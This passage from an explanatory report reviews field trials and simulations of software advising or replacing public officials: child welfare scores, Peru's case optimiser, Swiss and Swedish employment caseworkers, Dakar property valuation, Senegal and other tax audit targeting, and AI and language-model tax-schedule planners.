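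The tool also seems to have reduced unnecessary investigations of Black children. Without it, teams investigated them at much higher rates than other children, even after Grimon and Mills accounted for differences in risk. With it, teams investigated fewer Black children with low scores, and harm did not detectably increase. But about 170 of the children, under 4%, were Black, so a moderate increase in harm could have gone unnoticed.

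#### A second trial with a different response

*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a similar trial with 4,752 referrals in Northampton County. Supervisors who saw a risk score placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and gave them more services, but their decisions about other children changed little. Later reports of maltreatment fell, and there was no evidence that racial disparities widened.

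These supervisors moved towards the score, whereas the Colorado teams used it to think about other things. Both trials showed that a score can help, but they differed on how. Later reports are also a weaker measure than hospital records. A child in foster care no longer lives in the home the earlier reports were about, so reports could fall even if the placement did the child little good. Neither trial tested what happens when the score is wrong, as it has been for some child welfare workers elsewhere.

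### Peru's environmental agency

Peru's environmental enforcement agency, OEFA, went further and let software allocate cases. Its legal analysts prepare penalties against firms that break environmental rules. A case normally expires if the agency doesn't finish it within nine months of notifying the firm of the charges. Managers traditionally decided which analyst got which case. In 2023, with a large backlog, the agency hired dozens of temporary analysts and commissioned an optimiser to share out the work.

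The optimiser solves a knapsack problem, which means choosing the most valuable set of items that fits in a limited space. The space is an analyst's working time, and the items are cases that each take an estimated number of days. The agency ran the software many times and chose the allocation with the highest projected output among those that left few cases at risk of expiring.

Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026), in *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, followed 1,405 cases and 95 analysts. An optimiser assigned cases to all the analysts. The 56 analysts selected at random received those assignments, while for the other 39 the agency erased them and asked managers to distribute the same cases. Apart from a small number of cases that were later reassigned, the trial therefore compared managers alone with software alone, and it included no group of managers who saw the optimiser's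 list and could change it.

By the end of December, analysts had finished 44% of the cases that managers assigned and 38% of those that the optimiser assigned. After adjusting for differences between the cases and analysts, Ferreira and Cermeño León put the optimiser's shortfall at 5 percentage points. The evidence for this shortfall is fairly weak, because the adjusted estimate is significant only at the 10% level and the unadjusted one is 4.3 points with a standard error of 4.5. The agency also dropped 7 of the 46 lists meant for managers to fill, compared with 2 of the 58 from the optimiser, which could have affected the comparison. Fines and appeals were similar in both groups, so there is no sign that managers gained speed by accepting worse legal work.

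#### What the managers knew

The optimiser had estimates of how long cases would take, but not of how good each analyst was. The agency couldn't have provided those for everyone, because it hadn't yet hired 34 of the analysts when it ran the software. Managers assigned cases later and knew something about who wrote well and who could work under pressure.

Suppose two complex cases and two simple ones are all due in 30 working days. An experienced analyst needs 10 days for a complex case and 5 for a simple one. A new analyst needs 25 and 6. If the manager gives both complex cases to the experienced analyst and both simple ones to the new analyst, they finish in 20 and 12 days, and all four cases are on time. Giving each analyst one of each looks fairer on a spreadsheet because both get the same mix, but the experienced analyst then finishes in 15 days while the new one needs 31 and misses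 the deadline.

The agency's data fit this explanation. Experienced analysts were about 15 percentage points more likely than others to get a complex case when managers assigned the work, but only 3 points more likely under the optimiser. The optimiser's lists reduced timely completion by less than 1 point for simple cases and by about 9.5 points for complex ones, although the difference between the two effects is again significant only at the 10% level. Ferreira and Cermeño León connect their findings to a study of Senegal's tax audits, where inspectors also knew things that weren't in the data.

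A future version of the optimiser could include each analyst's speed on past complex cases. That wouldn't help with new staff, who have no past cases, but the agency could let managers swap cases after seeing the list. The trial didn't test such swaps.

#### Dates as advice

The software also suggested completion dates, which analysts could ignore. The researchers randomised which cases displayed these dates. Cases that displayed a date were about 4 percentage points more likely to finish on time, an effect that is also significant only at the 10% level.

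The effect was about 5 points when managers had assigned the cases and half a point when the optimiser had. Ferreira and Cermeño León take this as a sign that software works better when it complements managers' discretion than when it replaces it. That may be right, but chance could easily produce a gap of this size between the two effects.

It's also unclear whether the dates made analysts more productive. An analyst with ten cases and time for five might do the dated ones first and leave the others, so the dates would change which cases she finishes but not how many. Among analysts whose managers assigned their cases, those with more dated cases did finish more overall, but the managers may have given the dated cases to their best analysts.

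### Fribourg's unemployment forecasts

The Swiss canton of Fribourg wanted its employment service to identify people at risk of long unemployment and help them early. Caseworkers got a software forecast of how many days each new jobseeker would take to find work. As in Colorado, the software didn't recommend what to do.

In *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment*, Arni and Körtner (2026) study 3,183 jobseekers who registered between October 2013 and February 2014, and their 86 caseworkers. Each caseworker first recorded her own forecast. The software then showed her its forecast for a random half of her jobseekers. About three months later, the service asked caseworkers for an updated forecast.

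This design makes it possible to see how far advice changes beliefs. Let b be the caseworker's first forecast, p the software's, and λ the weight she puts on her own. Her new forecast is then

λb + (1 − λ)p.

If she expects 120 days, the software predicts 200, and λ is 0.75, she should move to 140. At λ = 1 she ignores the software. The more accurate she is relative to the software, the higher λ should be.

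Caseworkers' forecasts moved only slightly towards the software's, mainly when it predicted a short spell of unemployment. This result is tentative because only 1,174 jobseekers had both forecasts on file, and because caseworkers had learned a lot from three months of watching people look for work before they made the second one.

The caseworkers had good reason not to move their forecasts far. The software's forecasts explained less than 1% of the variation in how long people were actually unemployed, compared with 3.3% for the caseworkers' own. When the software predicted 100 more days for one person than for another, the real difference was about 4 days on average, and it was 33 days when caseworkers predicted the same gap. Part of the problem was the training data, which the canton had collected for only five months. Many people were still unemployed at the end of that period, so the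 developers had to use similar past cases to estimate how long they would stay unemployed.

#### Extra help for the wrong people

The forecasts changed what caseworkers did, but not in the way the canton wanted. When the software predicted that someone would find work within 90 days, caseworkers became more likely to hold a second meeting within a month. They didn't do more for people who were predicted to stay unemployed for a long time.

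The people who got this extra attention left unemployment faster, with no sign that they ended up in worse jobs. Because the forecasts were so inaccurate, these people were not much easier to place than anyone else. Their faster exits are therefore better evidence that an extra meeting helps than that the forecast does.

Arni and Körtner suggest that caseworkers put more effort into people who supposedly needed less help because they were trying to avoid blame. If the software predicts 80 days of unemployment and the person is still unemployed after 150, a supervisor may conclude that the caseworker didn't try hard enough. A preference for easy cases seems less likely, because without a forecast from the software, caseworkers didn't hold more early meetings with people they themselves expected to find work quickly.

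In their model, a supervisor tolerates a spell of up to κ times the forecast p. If the caseworker expects the spell to last b days without extra effort, she has to shorten it by a fraction

1 − κp/b

to stay within the limit. Suppose κ is 1.2 and she expects 120 days. A forecast of 80 days sets a limit of 96, so she has to shorten the spell by 20%. A forecast of 150 sets a limit of 180, and she needs to do nothing more. If she expects 300 days and the forecast is 80, she would have to shorten the spell by 68%, and may decide that it's hopeless. The model therefore predicts the most extra effort when both forecasts are short, which is where Arni and Körtner found it.

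This explanation fits the results, but nobody observed supervisors blaming caseworkers for missing a forecast. A service could test it by hiding the forecasts from supervisors in a random half of its offices. If caseworkers there stopped favouring people with short forecasts, blame would be the likely cause.

### Sweden's caseworkers and the recommendation they can reject

Caseworkers at Sweden's Public Employment Service get a recommendation from software, which estimates each person's chance of finding work and suggests either independent job search or a programme, such as coaching or vocational training. The caseworker then holds a remote meeting and decides.

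Rambjer (2025), in *Prediction versus Discretion*, examined 130,705 of these decisions, made by 892 caseworkers in 2022. Jobseekers book a time slot without knowing whom they will meet, so each caseworker sees a similar mix of people. Rambjer could therefore use the method that Angelova and colleagues had developed for bail judges.

Caseworkers departed from the recommendation in 13.5% of cases, but that average is misleading.

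| Software's recommendation | Decisions | Caseworker did something else |
|---|---|---|
| Independent search | 118,618 | 9.3% |
| Programme | 12,087 | 53.7% |

Caseworkers set aside more than half of the recommendations for a programme, even though the overall agreement rate was 86.5%. Some of these may not have been real overrides. The service doesn't record the final decision in a single field, so Rambjer had to infer many decisions from whether the person started a programme within three months. A caseworker who followed the recommendation could therefore be counted as disagreeing if the person waited longer than that for a place.

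Rambjer compared the people each caseworker left to search for work alone with those the software would have chosen if it had left the same share. The share of people who had full-time work within six months was 1.3 percentage points lower in the caseworkers' groups than it would have been in the software's. Only 20% of caseworkers did better than the software.

The software classified only 68% of outcomes correctly, compared with 57% for random classification. It relied heavily on averages for the jobseeker's postcode. The service manually checked case files and found that 20 to 25% mentioned a new job or course of study that was missing from the registry used to train the software. The service updated the software in April 2023 because it performed poorly.

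#### Greatest need or greatest benefit

The caseworkers might have had a good reason to depart from the software. It picks out people who are unlikely to find work alone, but they aren't always the people whom a programme helps most. The service cares about both. Rambjer writes the value of giving someone a programme as

α × (1 − y) + (1 − α) × g,

where y is the person's chance of finding work without it, g is how much the programme raises that chance, and α is the weight on need.

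Suppose that a programme would raise Anna's chance of finding work from 20% to 22%, and Björn's from 50% to 60%. Anna should get the place if only need counts (α = 1), and Björn should if only the benefit counts (α = 0). Their claims are equal when α is about 0.21, so anyone who gives need more weight than that should choose Anna. Software that predicts only y will choose her whatever the value of α.

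The average caseworker's departures from the recommendations reduced full-time employment after six months by about 1.4 percentage points, compared with following them all. If caseworkers had been choosing people like Björn, employment should have risen. The estimated loss after a year was smaller and not statistically significant, and some training may take longer than a year to improve employment. But there is no evidence so far that caseworkers were good at picking the people whom programmes help.

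#### What the override reasons reveal

The service requires caseworkers to give a reason when they reject a recommendation for job search assistance, the most common kind of coaching. Rambjer used these reasons to see which rejections turned out well. If caseworkers had picked people at random, about 56% would have found full-time work within six months.

| Reason for leaving the person to search alone | Employed within six months | People |
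|---|---|---|
| Already working or about to start a job | 79% | 1,164 |
| High chance of finding work | 62% | 502 |
| Jobseeker declined the programme | 24% | 195 |

Software misses facts such as a job offer, which a caseworker can learn by asking. Caseworkers were also somewhat better than chance at judging who would find work soon. But when they let someone skip a programme because the person didn't want it, that person usually stayed unemployed. A programme might not have helped, since reluctant participants may gain little from one, but the pattern suggests that the service should treat overrides for job offers and overrides for reluctance differently. It could accept a job offer without further questions and ask a second caseworker to review refusals.

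Caseworkers also sent more Swedish-born people to programmes than the software recommended, which narrowed the gap between them and immigrants. The software recommended programmes for 16.1% of immigrants and 6.6% of people born in Sweden, while caseworkers sent 15.3% and 12.7%. Rambjer calls the software's pattern a bias in favour of immigrants, because the gap was larger than the difference in job prospects could justify. Whether narrowing the gap was fairer depends on whether the programmes help people. When caseworkers departed from the software more often, employment fell among Swedish-born people and didn't change among immigrants, so the additional Swedish-born participants may not have benefited much.

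### Data, private information and feedback

Three differences between these cases could help to explain why officials added something in some of them and not in others.

| Place | Weakness in the data | What officials could know and the software didn't | When officials learn how a decision turned out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | Past inspectors decided what to record | Local reputation, recent changes | The same day, but only for places they visit |
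| Colorado | Predicts foster care, not harm itself | The new allegation | Often only if someone reports the family again |
| Peru | No measure of analysts' skill | Who can handle a complex case | Over weeks, as cases progress |
| Fribourg | Estimated outcomes for long spells | What jobseekers say and do after the first meeting | Over months |
| Sweden | Many new jobs missing from the registry | Job offers, willingness to take part | Rarely, because another caseworker usually takes over |

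Good data matter less than one might expect. Sweden's data were poor, but the software still did better than most caseworkers. Software should be compared with what officials can work out for themselves, and a 45-minute conversation, for example, may not reveal much about someone's job prospects. But forecasts that are almost unrelated to the outcome, as in Fribourg, can't improve anyone's judgement.

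Private information seems to matter more, but only when it bears on the result the agency wants. A social worker learns a great deal from the new allegation about whether a child is in danger now. A manager who knows which analysts are slow can prevent missed deadlines. Boston's inspectors surely knew things about their wards too, but that knowledge didn't lead them to the restaurants with the most violations. In Sweden, caseworkers acted on both job offers and refusals, but only the offers were useful information.

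Fast feedback didn't guarantee good judgement either. Boston's inspectors got feedback faster than any other officials discussed here, and a simple average still beat them. An inspector who finds three violations in a kitchen learns about that kitchen, but not about the worse one she left off her list. A department could correct this by sending each inspector to a few randomly chosen restaurants every month. She would see what she had been missing, and the developers would get data on restaurants that neither she nor the algorithm had chosen.

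## Assessing, auditing and designing taxes

Senegal's tax administration has tried software on two jobs, with opposite results. In Dakar, the capital, a formula valued properties much more accurately than officials did. But the half of the country's tax audits chosen by risk score uncovered far less evasion than the ones inspectors chose.

Assessing a property and auditing a firm both have a right answer, because the property has a market value and the firm has either paid the tax it owes or it hasn't, although evasion is much harder to observe than market value. The best tax schedule, meaning the rates that apply at each level of income, depends on how much more a society wants the rich to pay. Someone therefore has to choose what counts as "best" before software can look for the best schedule.

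### Valuing property in Dakar

Property owners in Senegal owe an annual tax on the rent their property earns or could earn. The rate is 8.6%, except that owners who live in their property pay only 3.6% on the first 1.5 million CFA francs of its yearly rental value. An owner-occupier therefore owes 3.6% on a home with a rental value of 1.5 million francs and 7.1%, or 355,000 francs, on one with a rental value of 5 million. The law is intended to make richer owners pay a higher rate.

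The administration had no good records of rents or sale prices, so it relied on officials' judgement. Knebelmann, Pouliquen and Sarr (2026), in *Discretion versus algorithms*, tested a formula as an alternative during the country's first digital property census. They randomly split 94 neighbourhoods, with over 41,600 properties, into two equal groups. In one group, officials asked occupants about rent and used their own judgement if nobody answered or the figure seemed unrealistic. In the other, officials entered 18 features visible from the street, such as the type of fence, and the formula calculated a value from these features and satellite data.

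The tablets didn't show officials the formula's value, so the officials had no recommendation to accept or reject. Like the trial in Peru, this one compared officials with software that replaced them.

Knebelmann and colleagues also calculated a value for the same properties without any of the officials' inputs. This simpler formula is

ln(value) = a + b × ln(built area) + c × floors + neighbourhood effect.

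The built area comes from satellite images, but the number of floors comes from people who had seen the building. The main results hold without the floor counts.

Licensed property assessors valued 4,916 properties after viewing them from outside. The researchers fitted both formulas to these valuations and used 2,289 of them as benchmark values for properties in the census. Assessors cost ten times as much per day as the census officials, so the government can't afford to send them to every property.

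| Method | Average error (million francs) | Tax rate, cheapest fifth | Tax rate, most expensive fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law applied to benchmark values | – | 4.4% | 8.6% |
| Officials' judgement | 8.5 | 3.8% | 1.7% |
| Formula with officials' inputs | 4.7 | 6.7% | 5.2% |
| Formula without officials' inputs | 3.7 | 5.4% | 6.6% |

The formula reduced the average error by 45% when officials supplied inputs and by 56% when they didn't. The table shows median tax rates, with each bill measured as a share of the benchmark value.

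Adding officials' inputs made the estimates less accurate, even though the longer formula fitted the assessors' data slightly better. Officials only had to fill in a form, but they often entered features wrongly. The type of cladding, which has six categories and takes some expertise to identify, caused the most trouble. With the assessors' own entries, the longer formula's average error would have been 1.9 million francs smaller.

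When officials used their own judgement, they billed owners of the most expensive properties at less than half the rate they charged owners of the cheapest. The simpler formula gave the most expensive properties a higher rate than the cheapest, but its rates still rose much less steeply than they are meant to under the law. Under the longer formula, the cheapest properties still had a higher rate than the most expensive ones.

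A formula also treats similar properties more alike. The identity of the visiting official accounted for 34% of the variation in errors when officials used their own judgement, and 9% when the formula used the officials' inputs.

#### Why officials undervalued expensive homes

The evidence suggests that officials undervalue expensive properties out of ignorance rather than because of bribes. Knebelmann and colleagues showed officials a photograph of an expensive property, told them the neighbourhood and asked for its rental value. Nobody could gain from a low answer, yet officials put it at 31% of the true value on average. In the census, the median valuation in the most expensive fifth of properties was 23% of the benchmark. It was 31% when the official had met the owner and 20% when they hadn't met. If bribes were the cause, valuations should be lower after a meeting, though the difference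 isn't statistically significant.

Most of these officials knew little about expensive housing. They were temporary staff with four days' training, and the tenants among them paid an average rent in the bottom 5% of market values. They also gave too little weight to size. Doubling the built area raises the value by about 43% in a formula fitted to assessors' valuations, but by only 28% in the same kind of formula fitted to officials' valuations.

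Officials who saw a fact sheet about Dakar's property values did no better in the photograph test, and officials' valuations in the census didn't improve as they visited more properties. Choosing more accurate officials would help more, but the researchers had to drop the least accurate 39% before the rest were about as accurate as the formula that used officials' inputs.

Some of the errors came from officials' ideas of fairness. They valued the same property 31% lower when the researchers said its owner was retired, and 42% of them disagreed that it was fair for a retired owner to pay the tax. Unlike the traffic engineer who counted bus passengers double, these officials had no authority to favor one group. Their job was to estimate market values, and the legislature was responsible for deciding on any relief for pensioners.

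#### The cheapest fifth

Officials kept some advantages over the simpler formula in valuing the cheapest fifth of properties. Their median valuation was 83% of the benchmark, while the formula's was 124%, so officials tended to undercharge these owners and the formula tended to overcharge them. Officials did relatively better on these properties when they met the owner or when the property had tenants, presumably because they learned the actual rent.

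The formulas had a smaller average error even in this group, because officials' valuations were much more scattered. Which method is better depends on how much worse it is to overcharge a poor owner than to undercharge one. When Knebelmann and colleagues surveyed owners, 63% of those with the cheapest properties preferred valuation by an official, which fits their interests. Owners of the most expensive properties mostly preferred the formula, although it would raise their bills the most.

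The researchers suggest that a government worried about overcharging could have officials assess the cheapest fifth of properties and use the simpler formula for the rest. But it would first have to predict which properties are in the cheapest fifth, and the prediction misses 17% of them. The owners of those properties would still get bills that are too high.

Governments could also let officials correct the formula case by case. Spain's Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that an individual inspection can override a formula's valuation. The Dakar trial didn't test this approach, because it had no group of officials who saw the formula's value and could change it. When the researchers added officials' valuations to the formula afterwards, the share of its predictions within 30% of the benchmark rose from 58% to 63%. Officials' valuations therefore added a little information, but probably not enough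 to justify sending an official to every house.

#### How far to trust the benchmark

The benchmark wasn't fully independent, because the same assessors also supplied the data used to fit the formulas. Testing the formulas on properties left out of that data barely changed the results, but that doesn't rule out a mistake that all the assessors share.

Knebelmann and colleagues also fitted formulas to values that owners and tenants gave in surveys. These formulas were less accurate but still did better than officials, although only the difference in median error was statistically significant. Assessors' values correlated at 0.74 with the rents officials recorded for fully rented properties. The assessors probably made some errors, but they would have to be badly wrong about expensive homes to explain valuations of 23%.

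The simpler formula produced better valuations and raised the total amount billed by 68%, but payments were only 15% higher because most owners didn't pay, whichever method was used to calculate their bill. The administration has since adopted the digital tool and begun working on extending the formula to the rest of the country.

### Choosing which firms to audit

An audit checks whether a firm has paid what it owes. Selecting a firm for audit doesn't create a debt. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, by contrast, software calculated the welfare debts that people had to repay. But audits take months of skilled work, and auditing an honest firm recovers nothing.

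In *Audit Selection Under Weak Fiscal Capacity*, their registration of the Senegal experiment, Bachas, Brockmeyer and Sarr (2019) wrote that inspectors may know things about firms that no database contains, but that letting them choose which firms to audit also lets them discriminate. In the experiment, inspectors chose half of the annual audit programme, and the other half was selected using a risk score with published rules.

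*Algorithms and Bureaucrats* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2025) reports that inspectors were 17 percentage points less likely to carry out audits selected by the score than audits they had chosen themselves. The score-selected audits also detected 47% less evasion and were less cost-effective. They didn't reduce corruption either, which removes one of the main arguments for taking the choice away from inspectors.

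Part of the 47% may reflect audits that inspectors never carried out. If inspectors carried out 80 of every 100 audits on their own list and 63 of every 100 on the score's list, and each audit found the same amount, the score's list would detect 21% less evasion than theirs. For the gap to reach 47%, each completed audit from the score's list would also have to find about a third less than one from the inspectors' list.

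#### Two lists with little in common

The experiment's first round involved 52 inspectors in the seven main tax centres, according to slides from EDI (2018), a research programme on economic development and institutions. It included 779 firms, some drawn at random, for desk audits, which inspectors carry out from the office.

| Who selected the firm | Firms | Average risk score |
|---|---|---|
| Risk score only | 284 | 95 |
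| Inspectors only | 263 | 33 |
| Both | 33 | 87 |
| Random draw | 199 | 25 |

Only 33 of the 296 firms that inspectors chose were also on the list selected by risk score. The inspectors' other choices had scores barely higher than those of firms drawn at random. If the score had been a good guide to evasion, audits of those firms should have found very little. But over the whole experiment, audits of the inspectors' choices found more than audits of firms selected by score, so the score probably missed much of what makes a firm worth auditing.

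#### Which figures are current

The results have changed considerably between versions. In a 2024 abstract, Brockmeyer reported that the two methods detected a similar amount of evasion, and that audits selected by the score were faster and needed fewer staff. In September 2025, Bachas and colleagues reported that audits selected by the score were 18 percentage points less likely to take place and detected 89% less evasion. Some catalogues, including the Centre for Economic Policy Research's, still show those figures.

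The latest figures, 17 points and 47%, appear on the World Bank's page for the study's data and code (Brockmeyer, Bachas and colleagues, 2026, *Reproducibility package for Algorithms And Bureaucrats*), which the bank created in January 2026 and last changed in February. Nobody has published a reason for the revision. The researchers may have corrected something while preparing their code for the bank's reviewers, who received three submissions, but that is a guess based on the timing.

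The reviewers, Reyes Retana and Smith (2026), in *Algorithms and Bureaucrats*, reran the code and reproduced every table and figure in the main paper. This shows that the code produces the published numbers, but it can't show that the researchers chose the right method. An official who had read only the 2024 abstract might reasonably have adopted the score to save staff time. The latest abstract supports leaving the choice to inspectors, but the result has changed from no difference to 89% to 47%, so it is not yet a safe basis for calculating how much revenue using a score would lose.

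### Why the two experiments differ

The same tax administration took part in both experiments, but almost everything else was different.

| | Property valuation | Audit selection |
|---|---|---|
| Officials | Temporary staff with four days' training | Highly skilled tax inspectors |
| What the software learned from | 4,916 professional valuations | No measured evasion; the score followed international practice |
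| What it had to predict | Rental value, mostly from size and location | Income that a firm may be hiding |
| Who had to act on the result | Nobody; the value went straight onto the tax roll | Inspectors, who could leave the audit undone |
| How researchers measured success | Assessors' valuations | Evasion that the inspectors detected |

Knebelmann and colleagues point to the training data. The designers of the valuation formula could fit it to thousands of correct valuations before the census began, while the designers of the audit score had no measure of evasion to fit theirs to. Better data would not have solved the whole problem, since Bachas and colleagues estimate that even a machine-learning model would have raised detected evasion only moderately.

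Evasion is harder to predict because the taxpayer controls much of the evidence. Satellite images show the size of a building, but a firm can leave cash sales out of its accounts. An inspector may have heard about those sales from a competitor or noticed that the firm's shop is always full.

The last two rows of the table also matter because the score's selections were compared with the inspectors' own, and the same inspectors audited both. An inspector who chose a firm because it sells for cash also knows where to look for the missing tax. If she gets the same firm as a name on a list, she may check the invoices, find them in order and move on. The score would then appear to have been wrong about a firm that was in fact evading tax.

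Knebelmann and colleagues cite a survey in which 80% of the inspectors favoured data-driven selection, so hostility to software is not an obvious explanation. But people can support a method in principle and still put more effort into cases they chose themselves. To separate the effect of choosing firms from that of detecting problems in them, the administration could give inspectors a mixed list of firms, some picked by colleagues and some selected using the score, without revealing which were which. If the gap disappeared, the inspectors' advantage would lie in knowing where to look in the firms they chose, and giving a reason for each score-based selection might help.

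### Simulated audits in Italy and Pakistan

Two studies of past records are more favourable to software. In *Refining public policies with machine learning*, Battaglini, Guiso and colleagues trained a random forest, the kind of model used for Boston's restaurants, to predict how much evasion an audit would detect. They used about 19 million tax returns from Italian sole proprietors and the results of 257,701 audits.

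Under the proposal, the agency would keep 90% of its audits and replace only the 10% with the lowest predictions. Dropping those audits would lose just 3.1% of the evasion detected, so the model was good at identifying audits that weren't worth doing.

Choosing the replacements is harder, because the evasion in returns that the agency never audited is unknown (the selective labels problem). But the agency has five years to audit a return, so it later audits some that it passed over at first. Battaglini and colleagues drew their replacements from these later audits, whose results are known. Replacing the weakest tenth of audits with the later audits that had the highest predicted evasion raised detected evasion by 39% and the amount recovered by 29%.

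For that to happen, the new tenth of audits must detect about 42% of the original total, or more than four times as much per audit as the average. Some returns evidently contain that much evasion. But bringing forward an audit that the agency would have done anyway raises revenue this year and lowers it later. For a lasting gain, the agency must find equally good cases among the returns it would otherwise never audit. It has many to choose from, since it audits only about 2% of returns. But the returns it audited later may have been unusual, for example because someone reported the owner.

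Under the more cautious assumption that the replacements are only average, detected evasion rises by 6.5% and recovered tax by 7.4%. This estimate seems a safer guide for a tax agency because most of the gain comes from dropping bad audits, which the model has proved able to identify.

The Italian and Senegalese results are compatible. The Italian model was trained on a very large number of completed audits, and it would keep most of the inspectors' choices. The simulation also assumed that every audit the model selected took place. The gains would be smaller if Italian inspectors skipped the software's cases as often as inspectors in Senegal did.

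Data from Pakistan avoid the problem of selective labels more cleanly, because the government assigned audits completely at random in some years. Lacoste and Farooq (2025), in *Optimal Audit Targeting with Machine Learning*, trained several models on those years and tested them on others. They estimate that the actual programme lost about 173,000 rupees per audit in net revenue, while the best targeting policy would have gained 285,000. This result also comes from a simulation, and no inspector has yet used the policy to select audits.

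Lacoste and Farooq found that targeting only the money an audit recovers immediately is a mistake. Suppose one audit recovers 100,000 rupees and has no later effect, while another recovers 40,000 and leads the taxpayer to pay 30,000 more in each of the next three years. The second is worth 130,000. Software trained to maximise immediate recovery would pick the first, and a supervisor who scored inspectors on the same measure would reward them for the same mistake.

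### The AI Economist

Choosing an objective is much harder in designing a tax schedule than in auditing, because a finance ministry has to weigh the incomes of some people against those of others. An auditor's objective is fairly narrow. Italian law, for example, requires the revenue agency to pursue the fullest possible payment of tax.

The best-known attempt to have software design a schedule is the AI Economist, from the software company Salesforce. Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2022), in *The AI Economist*, used reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method behind Tennessee's speed limits. It works as follows:

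1. A small group of simulated workers move around a map, gather wood and stone, trade them and build houses for income. Some are more skilled and earn more for each house.
2. Each worker learns to maximise its own reward, which rises with income and falls with effort. An extra coin adds less to the reward of a worker who already has many.
3. At the start of each tax year, a program called the planner sets a tax rate for each income bracket. It receives data on incomes and trade, but not on workers' skills.
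4. The simulation collects the tax and shares the revenue equally among the workers.
5. The planner gets a score for how the economy did and adjusts the way it sets rates. The workers adapt to the new rates, and the process repeats many times.

Training the workers and the planner together is difficult. A worker that is still learning acts almost at random, so the planner can learn little from its response to a tax. The developers therefore trained the workers without taxes first, then phased the taxes in.

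#### What the planner maximises

In the main experiments, the score is equality multiplied by productivity. Productivity is total income. Equality runs from 0, when one worker has all the income, to 1, when all workers have the same income.

Suppose that schedule A produces total income of 100 and equality of 0.6, and schedule B produces 80 and 0.8. Multiplying income by equality gives A a score of 60 and B a score of 64, so the planner recommends B. If the designers had used the square root of equality, which makes inequality count for less, A would score about 77 and B about 72, and the planner would recommend A for the same economy.

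Multiplying income by equality is a reasonable way to stop the planner from sacrificing one entirely for the other. But a ministry that adopted the planner's tax schedule would also be adopting the formula's implicit view of how much income a society should give up for equality, and few voters would recognise the formula as a political choice.

#### The comparison with Saez

Zheng, Trott and colleagues compared the planner with a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez, a standard result in the theory of income tax. It gives the marginal rate, meaning the tax on the next unit of income, as

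τ = (1 − G) / (1 − G + αe).

G is the value that society places on an extra dollar for people above that income, compared with 1 for the average person. The number e measures how strongly people's income responds to tax, and α describes how much income is taxed at that point relative to the number of people above it. The flat-tax formula in the first section is the special case with G = 0 and α = 1.

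If α is 2, e is 0.25 and society gives no weight to extra income for people above that level (G = 0), the rate is 67%. Raising G to 0.4 lowers it to 55%, while keeping G at 0 and raising e to 1 lowers it to 33%. The formula's great advantage is that it separates disagreements about values, such as what G should be, from disagreements about fact, such as the size of e, which tax records can help to settle.

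Its weakness is that it leaves out much of what people do. In the simulation, workers trade with each other, so a tax on one changes the prices others face. They also learn to lower their tax by shifting income between years. If the tax rate is 40% on the first 50 coins earned in a year and 20% above that, a worker who earns 50 coins in each of two years pays 40 in total, while one who earns all 100 in a single year pays 30.

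In a simple one-step economy, where theory gives the best tax schedule, the planner found that schedule. In the full simulation, it did better than the Saez formula, and an earlier version of the study, from 2020, reported a 16% improvement in equality times productivity over the best alternative. The Saez formula was derived to maximise a weighted sum of people's welfare rather than equality times productivity, but the planner also did better when the researchers scored both on the workers' total welfare, which makes the result more convincing.

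#### Tests with people

The 2020 version also included games with human players on Mechanical Turk. Each player controlled a worker in a simplified version of the economy and earned real money based on the result. The tax schedule the planner had learned from simulated workers did about as well as the Saez schedule on equality times productivity, and better on a measure that gives more weight to people with low incomes.

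The schedule's clear lead in the simulation disappeared on the main score when people replaced the simulated workers. It still matched a leading formula, which is impressive for a schedule learned without any human data. But the players were moving pieces around a map for about an hour. They couldn't change careers, hire an accountant or emigrate, and those responses largely determine how much revenue a real tax raises.

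### Workers made from language models

Since 2025, researchers have replaced the simulated workers with language models, hoping the models will behave more like people. In *LLM Economist*, Karten, Li and colleagues (2025) give each model a persona, with an income and background drawn from US census statistics, and the model decides how much to work under a given tax. Another language model, the planner, proposes rates for the US federal brackets and revises them after seeing the results. With up to 100 workers, the planner's schedules produced more total welfare than the Saez formula. *TaxAgent* (2025) similarly simulates households and a government, and also reports a better balance of equality and efficiency than the Saez formula or US federal taxes.

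A persona can take account of things that are hard to put in an equation, such as a parent's reluctance to work evenings, but its response to tax comes from the model's training and the wording of the prompt. An economist who uses the Saez formula has to state and defend a value for the elasticity e. The answer from a population of language models also depends on e, but nobody states its value.

To test whether simulated workers respond to taxes as real ones do, researchers could raise the simulated workers' tax rate by 5 percentage points, record how much less they earn and compare that with the effect of a similar reform in real tax records. They should use a reform that took place after the model's training data ends, because a model that has read about an older reform may simply repeat the published result. They should also try differently worded prompts and models from several developers.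 If the estimates ranged from 0.2 to 0.8, the simulation would be no more useful than a guess for choosing a tax rate.

Beating the Saez formula in a simulation doesn't answer this question, because the researchers score the planner with the same artificial workers it learned from. In Dakar, the scores at least came from professionals who had looked at real houses.

### What finance ministries use

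No finance ministry is publicly known to have set tax rates on the advice of the AI Economist or a simulation built on language models. The evidence on software that designs tax schedules therefore comes only from researchers' experiments, and there are no official decisions to compare it with.

Ministries routinely use computer models, but mostly of a different kind, called microsimulation. A microsimulation model contains the tax and benefit rules and a large sample of real households. Officials propose a change, such as raising the top rate by 2 points, and the model recalculates every household's tax. EUROMOD, which the European Commission maintains, does this for EU countries. The basic calculation assumes that people's earnings stay the same, but analysts can add estimates of how people would respond.

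A microsimulation model forecasts the effects of a plan someone else has chosen. It can estimate that a reform would raise 3 billion euros and leave 400,000 pensioners worse off, but it has no score for judging whether the revenue justifies those losses. The AI Economist's planner has such a score, so it can recommend a tax schedule. A ministry could ask the planner for the best schedule under each of several scores, run those schedules through its own microsimulation model, and show ministers who would gain and lose. Ministers could then see how much the advice depends on the choice of score before accepting any of it.

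## Machine advice compared with committees

A cabinet usually has to approve a finance minister's tax schedule. Parole boards, school committees and central banks also decide as groups, whereas a bail judge decides alone. Groups are harder for software to beat, because a group can be right more often than any of its members. An evaluator who compares an advisory system with the average member may conclude that the system is better than the committee when it is worse.

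### What a committee adds and where it goes wrong

Suppose five councillors must decide whether a bar can stay open until 2 a.m. All five know two points in its favour: the owner pays her taxes, and the shops on either side support her. Three councillors each know one point against it that nobody else knows. One has heard about a fight last month, another knows that the hospital opposite has moved a ward to the front of the building, and the third remembers that the owner's previous bar sold alcohol to teenagers. If every point counts the same, all five would vote yes without discussion. After sharing what they know, they would have three points against and two in favour, so they would refuse.

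Software could reach the same answer if someone gave it all five points, but some of them may exist only in councillors' heads.

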